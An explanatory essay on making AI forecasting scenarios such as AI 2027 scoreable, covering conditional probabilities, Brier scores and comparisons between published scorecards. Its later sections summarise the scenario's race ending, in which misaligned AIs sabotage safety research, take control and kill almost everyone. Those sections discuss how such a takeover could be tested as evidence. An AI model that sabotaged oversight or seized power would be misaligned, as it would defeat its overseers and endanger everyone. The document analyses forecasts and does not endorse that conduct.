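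The conditions should also be measurable. *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds* recommends a continuous scale where possible, such as vaccine coverage. For AI, a good equivalent would be the computing power used in the largest training run. Some of the Centre for Future Generations' nine yes-or-no questions are measurable, such as whether anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. But another is whether a method is known that "robustly ensures" that AI shares its developer's goals, even when humans can no longer judge its work. Nobody could confirm a yes, because the method would have to work in cases that people can't check.

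The scenarios built on those questions also mix claims that can be scored with claims that are hard to score. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) states in its "Plateau" scenario that the largest public models use well over 10²⁷ operations by mid-2026, which a grader can look up. It also assumes that building AI into complex business processes "takes years, not months", which almost any outcome could satisfy.

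Scenarios meant to show the range of outcomes should span the uncertainty. Runge and colleagues suggest taking values from the two ends of an 80% to 95% interval, or going further out to prepare for surprises. For example, Kokotajlo's simple calculation from August gave May 2028 as the date for the automation of coding. It started from a twofold speed-up, but the evidence he considered ranged from a speed-up of 1.04, which he regarded as roughly a lower bound, to the factor of four from Anthropic's survey. With his other assumptions unchanged, the lower figure moves the date to spring 2030 and the higher one to autumn 2027. Readers would learn more from two scenarios at those ends than from one in the middle, though the two would still leave out uncertainty about how fast the speed-up is growing.

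Howerton and Lessler also want modellers to write the evaluation plan when they design the scenarios, so that nobody can choose a flattering method later. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025, the result depended on the method. They found progress at 58% to 66% of the story's pace if they first grouped the predictions into categories, 75% if they averaged the individual predictions, and 84% if they took the median. They preferred the less flattering method and explained why, but less scrupulous authors could have reported 84%. A plan published with the scenario would have settled the method in advance, and perhaps improved the measures too. The group's largest error was about how prominent AI had become in public opinion, and the group later wondered whether it had chosen the wrong survey to measure that.

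Howerton and Lessler accept that some useful scenarios can't be evaluated, because the purpose of the exercise has to come first. An author who writes such a scenario should tell readers that it can't be evaluated.

### One story, a set, or a weighted set

A single story can go into the most detail, and its author can attach a probability to every important step. But readers have to imagine everything else that might happen. AI 2027, for example, leaves them to imagine what would happen if progress were slower.

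An unweighted set like the Centre's describes several such worlds without assigning them probabilities. It is useful for testing a plan, since a policy that works in all five scenarios is safer than one that works only in "Plateau". But it gives no basis for dividing a limited budget among the scenarios.

In a weighted set, each scenario has a probability. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible outcome. Stories rarely cover them all, so the author may have to add a scenario called "something else" and state its probability honestly. If ten detailed endings have a 3% chance each, "something else" gets 70%.

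The Forecasting Research Institute avoided this problem by describing slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asking its panel of experts which scenario would best match the world at the end of 2030. One of the three is always the closest, even if none fits well. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. If AI does the first two but not the third, the panel can still choose the closest scenario.

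The weights are easy to misread, though, because they are forecasts of how a vote will split. In the results quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the average expert thinks that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 28% will choose "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". One expert might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another sees a 23% chance that everyone will. Both would answer 23%, but the first thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible. The panel will also judge its own forecasts, so members may be tempted to see the world they predicted. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a later round that asked when the rapid scenario would arrive. The answers are dates, which are easier to interpret.

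Readers can also update true probabilities as events unfold. Suppose an author gives slow progress a probability of 30%, moderate 50% and rapid 20%. The author also estimates the chance that AI will outcompete nearly all software engineers well before 2030, at 10% under slow progress, 30% under moderate and 80% under rapid. If this happens, readers can multiply each scenario's probability by the matching estimate and rescale the results to sum to 100%, which gives 9%, 44% and 47%. Without the initial probabilities, readers would know that rapid progress had become more likely, but not whether they should now expect it.

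### The case against probabilities

The researchers at the Centre considered giving their scenarios likelihoods but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to take each possibility seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it, instead of asking which was most probable. Their worry is reasonable, since an official who sees "5%" beside a disaster may stop reading. The numbers would also have rested on judgement, and printing them can make a guess look like a measurement.

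But people weight scenarios even when no numbers are given. The Centre had already discarded combinations that it thought implausible, which amounts to giving them a probability close to zero. An official who prepares for one scenario and ignores another is also weighting them, and nobody can check the weights. An author with only a rough guess can write "between 5% and 20%", which shows how rough the guess is and can still turn out to be a poor estimate. Without a number, readers have to guess what the author meant, as Redwood Research had to with "we expect".

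The objection is strongest where the scenarios depend on what the reader decides. A senator gains little from being told there is a 70% chance the Senate will do nothing, and might even take it as a reason not to try. AI Futures Project has a related reason for declining to estimate the odds of a slowdown. It thinks a forecast that assumes full speed is more informative than one that tries to allow for every possible delay. But an investor, who has no vote in the Senate, needs the 70% estimate.

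Authors can serve both kinds of reader by stating the numbers separately. They should always give the probability of the outcome under each condition and, if they recommend a decision, its effect. The probability of the condition can go on a separate line, for readers who have no say in whether the condition is met.

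## How should a scenario be scored when its date arrives?

Once an author has stated each probability separately, a grader can score each one. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A confident forecast scores close to 0 if it is right and close to 1 if it is wrong, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

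### Scoring the rewritten sentence

The rewritten sentence gave a 70% chance that no restriction on training would be in force. It put the chance that AI would automate AI research by the end of 2027 at 50% without a restriction and 10% with one. Suppose a rival forecaster gave only one number, a 20% chance of that happening without a restriction.

| What happens | Author on the condition | Author on the milestone | Rival on the milestone |
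|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction, milestone reached | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| No restriction, milestone not reached | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Restriction, milestone reached | 0.49 | 0.81 | Cancelled |
| Restriction, milestone not reached | 0.49 | 0.01 | Cancelled |

If nobody restricts training and the milestone arrives, the author scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25 and the rival scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The author's score is better because it is lower, but someone who knew nothing about the subject and guessed 50% would have scored the same.

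If Congress restricts training and the milestone doesn't arrive, the grader cancels the author's 50% forecast, because it assumed no restriction. The 10% forecast, which assumed a restriction, applies instead and scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. The author also gave a 70% chance that there would be no restriction, and that forecast scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A single overall grade would hide that the author was right about AI under a restriction but wrong about Congress.

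Luck strongly affects any one score, but over many forecasts people do best by stating what they believe. If the true chance of the milestone without a restriction is 50%, forecasts like the author's will average 0.25 and forecasts like the rival's 0.34. If the true chance is 20%, the rival's average falls to 0.16 and the author's stays at 0.25.

### The warning that nobody gets to score

Cancelling is fair, but it lets an author who expects people to heed a warning exaggerate it without risking a worse score. Suppose the author's 50% forecast frightens Congress into restricting training. The forecast then gets no score, just as it would have if the author had said 99%. The author might also claim that the warning worked, but that claim would still have to pass the test for successful precautions.

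Giving a probability for both branches helps a little, because one of them will always get a score. But a good score for the 10% is almost no evidence of whether the 50% was reasonable. The overall probability of 38% gets a score whatever Congress does (0.38 if the milestone arrives and 0.14 if it doesn't), but that score mixes errors about AI with errors about politics.

Forecasts of earlier signs are more useful, as long as they fall due before anyone can act on the warning. Suppose the author also gives a 60% chance that a controlled experiment in March 2027 will find that AI triples programmers' speed. If the experiment finds almost no gain, the 50% forecast looks too high, even if Congress restricts training in May and nobody ever scores that forecast.

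### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

AI 2027 gives no probability for most of its events, so a grader can't calculate Brier scores for them. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo instead gave each measurable prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, where 1 means progress is on schedule and 0.5 means it is half as fast as the scenario predicted.

OpenAI's valuation is an easy example to check. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in early April 2025. In the story, valuations reach $500 billion in June, two to three months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, which is between 33% and 50% of the scenario's pace. Lifland later gave the grade as 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts.

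When he wrote that comment, a few months after the grading, he thought valuations had by then roughly reached the trillion dollars that the story gives for April 2026. He was relying partly on private-market prices. A reader who accepted only official figures put OpenAI at $852 billion. Valuations also jump when a company raises money, so the grade for a predicted valuation can change a lot within weeks.

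Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the dates in AI 2027 using their overall figure for progress, which was about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI 2027 has coding automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65% of the pace, these milestones would take 32 and 51 months, arriving in late 2027 and mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly than before, and adjusting for that gave mid-2028 to mid-2030.

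A score of 65% is bad for the story, but Kokotajlo and Lifland had both expected AGI later than the story has it. Suppose the story reaches AGI in October 2027, 30 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median at the time was 2028. If that means mid-2028, it was 39 months away, which implies 77% of the story's pace. Lifland's median of 2031 implies about 40%. A result of 65% is between the two, so neither of them has much reason to change his mind.

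### Choices that moved the grade

Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gave 75%, largely because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If, hypothetically, those seven were at 100% and the other eight, spread over four categories, were each at 50%, the average would be 73% across predictions but only 60% across categories. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred categories, with good reason, because they are less sure about what AI can do with a given amount of computing power than about how much companies will have.

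The team published two figures for progress in coding time horizons (at an 80% success rate), both based on the same measurements. Progress was 1.04 times the predicted pace when compared with a typical run of the team's April 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. It was 0.66 times the predicted pace when compared with the erroneous curve on the graph that the team had used for promotion. The first figure is the better one for judging the model. But most readers probably saw the graph and not the model, and for them 0.66 is the fairer grade.

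The prediction for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real programming problems, was a clearer miss. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The team counted 74.5% as the best actual score, a gain of only 2.5 of the predicted 13 points. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment, reports 80% for the same model in August and 82% for a newer one at the end of September, and calls the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from letting a model try each problem several times and submit its best answer. If AI 2027 had specified which kind of score it was predicting, the two graders would have had no reason to disagree.

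The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research, 17%, is the hardest to interpret. Second Thoughts took it to mean that the speed-up was 17% of the predicted amount. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this was a misunderstanding. After publishing AI 2027, they had lowered their estimate of what the speed-up had been in early 2025, but they still measured progress from the original, higher estimate.

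Suppose the story has AI speeding up research by a factor of 1.2 at the start of a period and 1.4 at the end, and graders later decide that the true figures were 1.05 and 1.23. The speed-up grew by 0.18 of the predicted 0.20, a pace of 90%, but measuring from the story's starting point of 1.2 gives growth of only 0.03, a pace of 15%. The low grade is still a valid criticism, because the team was wrong about what AI could do at the time of publication, but it doesn't mean that progress since then has been slow. Even Lifland misstated the grade when he explained it. He wrote that the pace was "17% slower" than predicted, which would be a good grade, though in the same comment he explained why the number was so low.

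The overall grade rose to about 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. Some of the increase may come from changes in the method. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench, which had done poorly, but also the late-2025 predictions about computing power, many of which had done well. If they had also published the August grade under the February rules, readers could have seen how much of the change came from faster progress.

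By November, Lifland and colleagues put the measure with the earlier 17% grade five months ahead of the story, using METR's uncertain estimates for Anthropic. Research probably did speed up in 2026, but such a large change in nine months also reflects how little anyone can measure.

### Independent scorecards

Someone with no connection to the AI 2027 team has tracked 53 of the scenario's predictions on a public website for about a year. In April 2026 the tracker listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, for a total of 27, or 51%. Four were behind. The other 22 had no clear verdict because the evidence was only starting to appear or it was too early to test them. Leaving those out raises the success rate to 27 of 31, or 87%.

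The tracker's maintainer noticed that most predictions about AI's capabilities were late, while those about security and politics were often early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) points to the same pattern. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had contributed to the AI 2027 timeline forecast and had expected superhuman coders only in 2032. Its update compares Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, with the AI hackers in the story. After a year in which many events had resembled the story, the company moved that date to 2031.

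Some of these resemblances are loose. In the story, the leading company sidelines or fires people sympathetic to AI safety in May 2027. FutureSearch matches this with the Pentagon designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026. Both involve politics and safety, but a government blacklisting a company is different from a company sidelining its staff. A grader who looks through a year of news for anything similar will nearly always find something. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many of a story's details were right.

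Graders have also disagreed about "Situational Awareness", a June 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027. A scorecard from March 2026 listed revenue as his clearest miss, because he had predicted 100 billion dollars a year by mid-2026 and the highest current estimate was 60 billion. A commenter objected that being off by less than a factor of two wasn't bad, especially with months to go. Another grader, writing around the essay's second anniversary, gave no verdict on revenue and named the claim that freely downloadable models would fade as the clearest miss, because Chinese ones were only three to six months behind the best models.

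Even that verdict depends on how one reads the essay. If Aschenbrenner meant that the very best models would stay private, he was right. The grader chose a broader reading because the essay's policy advice depends on American companies keeping a lasting lead, and he admitted that this choice decided the verdict. He also committed in advance, as few other graders have, to reopening the question if the gap grew beyond 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

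The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has the longest record of the group. It has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. That was a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. The report states that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," so it gives itself no credit for such cases.

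| Scorecard | Stricter count | More generous count |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tracker of AI 2027 | 51% | 87% (leaving out unclear cases) |
| "Situational Awareness" after two years | 3 of 8 | 3 of 4 (leaving out open cases) |
| State of AI Report | 48% | 57% (half credit for partial hits) |

These percentages don show whether the forecaster was any good, because we don't know how likely each prediction was meant to be. Suppose the State of AI Report had given each of its 69 forecasts a 50% chance. Its success rate of 48%, counting partial hits as misses, would then be almost exactly as expected. If it had given each an 80% chance, the same record would show serious overconfidence, with an average Brier score of 0.35. The report says it prefers unlikely events to safe predictions, which makes 48% look respectable, but it gave no probabilities.

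### Who should grade, and by what rule?

Authors who grade their own scenario know what they meant, which helps them but can also tempt them to interpret it in their own favor. The AI 2027 team resisted that temptation when choosing an average, and the State of AI Report publishes a reason for every verdict so that readers can dispute it. Outside graders have their own interests too. The tracker's maintainer built it because people around him dismissed AI 2027 too easily, and the second grader of "Situational Awareness" runs a website that benefits from attention. Both graders of that essay had help from Claude, so an AI company's product did much of the judging of predictions about AI companies. It would be better to have two graders who disagree about AI and to publish both sets of verdicts.

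A rule written in advance prevents many disputes, but not all. The research institute Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people made predictions for 2025. One question asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. OpenAI removed the category in April, so nobody could score the answers. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) also found a prediction hard to score. Its author had predicted in January that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After dozens of new AI proofs, the prediction seemed to have clearly failed, but on a closer look the result seemed more ambiguous.

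Graders also have to notice which predictions were easy. AI 2027 describes developers training models to follow a written document of goals and rules. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked this correct but added that it was already true when they published and that "this was an easy one". Harder predictions about politics did worse. In the story, China's government merges its leading AI projects in mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues concluded in August that this had probably not happened. They also found that the leading American companies were less secure than in the story. The story was closer on Chinese models, which it put about six months behind, when the real gap was about seven.

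### What early predictions say about the takeover ending

A reader of Second Thoughts complained that AI 2027 is two stories. Until early 2027, AI improves in ways that many people expected, and then it suddenly takes over most office work. Even if the first part comes true, that doesn't show that the second will.

The complaint is largely right, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose one theory says that AI will lead to a takeover and another says that it will remain an ordinary technology. If the takeover theory gives fast-growing revenue an 80% chance and the ordinary theory gives it 75%, then growing revenue shifts the odds towards takeover by a factor of only 1.07. Even ten such successes, if they were independent, would less than double the odds. Now suppose the takeover theory gives a 40% chance that a company will catch its AI sabotaging safety research in 2027, and the ordinary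 theory gives 5%. Seeing that once would shift the odds by a factor of eight. (The percentages are invented.)

The blogger thought the two camps wouldn't disagree much about events before very capable AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be plenty of evidence before then, but people would have to look for it carefully and might not change their minds. Both could be right. The best evidence would come from inside AI companies, and a commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grades points out that nobody can yet measure whether a model shares its makers' goals the way they can measure its coding ability.

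The race ending is especially hard to score as it unfolds. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that the misaligned AIs in the story help run companies and governments, and wait until they can survive without people before killing almost everyone in 2030. The race ending therefore predicts a peaceful and prosperous 2029, but we would also see that if AI were safe, so such a year shouldn't count as evidence for either possibility.

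But the path to that ending includes visible events. In 2027 the company finds signs that its AI is sabotaging safety research, and in 2028 robots begin building more robots on a huge scale. If 2028 ends without such an industrial boom, that will be evidence against the story's route to takeover, or at least its timing, but weaker evidence against slower routes.

Brier scores also help little with small probabilities of disaster. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI takeover by 2030 a 10% chance and another gives it 1%. If no takeover happens, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.0001. The difference is tiny, although the first forecaster thought the danger ten times as great and may have recommended very different policies.

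### An order for grading

Many disputes about failed scenarios begin with the outcome. A fairer grader would leave it until the conditions are clear and ask four questions in this order:

1. Was the condition met?
2. Which of the author's forecasts applies, given the answer?
3. How likely did the author say the result was?
4. What did rival forecasters say at the time?

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2027, someone grading the AI 2027 team's November 2026 forecast first checks whether anyone substantially and deliberately slowed AI development. If so, the forecast is cancelled, because the team gave no probability for that case. If not, the forecast is scored. Members of the team had put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%, so the most cautious would get a Brier score of 0.12 and the most confident 0.42. If AGI does arrive before 2028, the two scores are swapped.

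Rival forecasts show whether a miss was avoidable. AI 2027 made a common mistake in expecting too high a score on SWE-bench Verified, and respondents to Epoch AI's survey made it too. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. Both the survey and AI 2027 had predicted scores close to the practical limit, since all the models Epoch had tested had together solved only 87% of the problems.

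On revenue, however, AI 2027 clearly did better than the survey. It predicted that the leading company would be earning 18 billion dollars a year by the end of 2025, and OpenAI reached about 20 billion. The survey's median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was 16 billion, and the true figure was 30.4 billion. Planned Obsolescence, a blog whose author took part in the survey, reports the same pattern in its own forecasts, which were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. AI 2027 had the advantage of being published in April 2025, whereas the blog's author answered the survey in December 2024.

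This comparison works only if sceptics make forecasts too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) predicts that AI will not outperform most AI researchers or programmers, and it rejects AI 2027's claim that by July 2027 people will be able to make a game of 2025 quality in a month. A grader can check the claim about games in July 2027. The prediction that language models will still be "very stupid" is much harder to score. The paper also gives no probabilities, so if AI does produce such a game, readers won't know how surprised its author should be.

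Probabilities matter most when a grader wants to judge a forecaster and not just one forecast. No single outcome can refute a 20% forecast, but the outcomes of many such forecasts can show that the forecaster's probabilities were too low or too high. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of twenty independent events. If those probabilities are right, about four of the events should happen, and the chance that ten or more will happen is roughly 0.3%. If ten or more do happen, the forecaster's probabilities were almost certainly too low.

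AI forecasts are rarely independent, though. If a new training method makes all AI improve faster than expected, forecasts about coding, revenue and research will be wrong together. Twenty forecasts for 2027 may then provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, so it will take several years of forecasts to show whether a forecaster is well calibrated.
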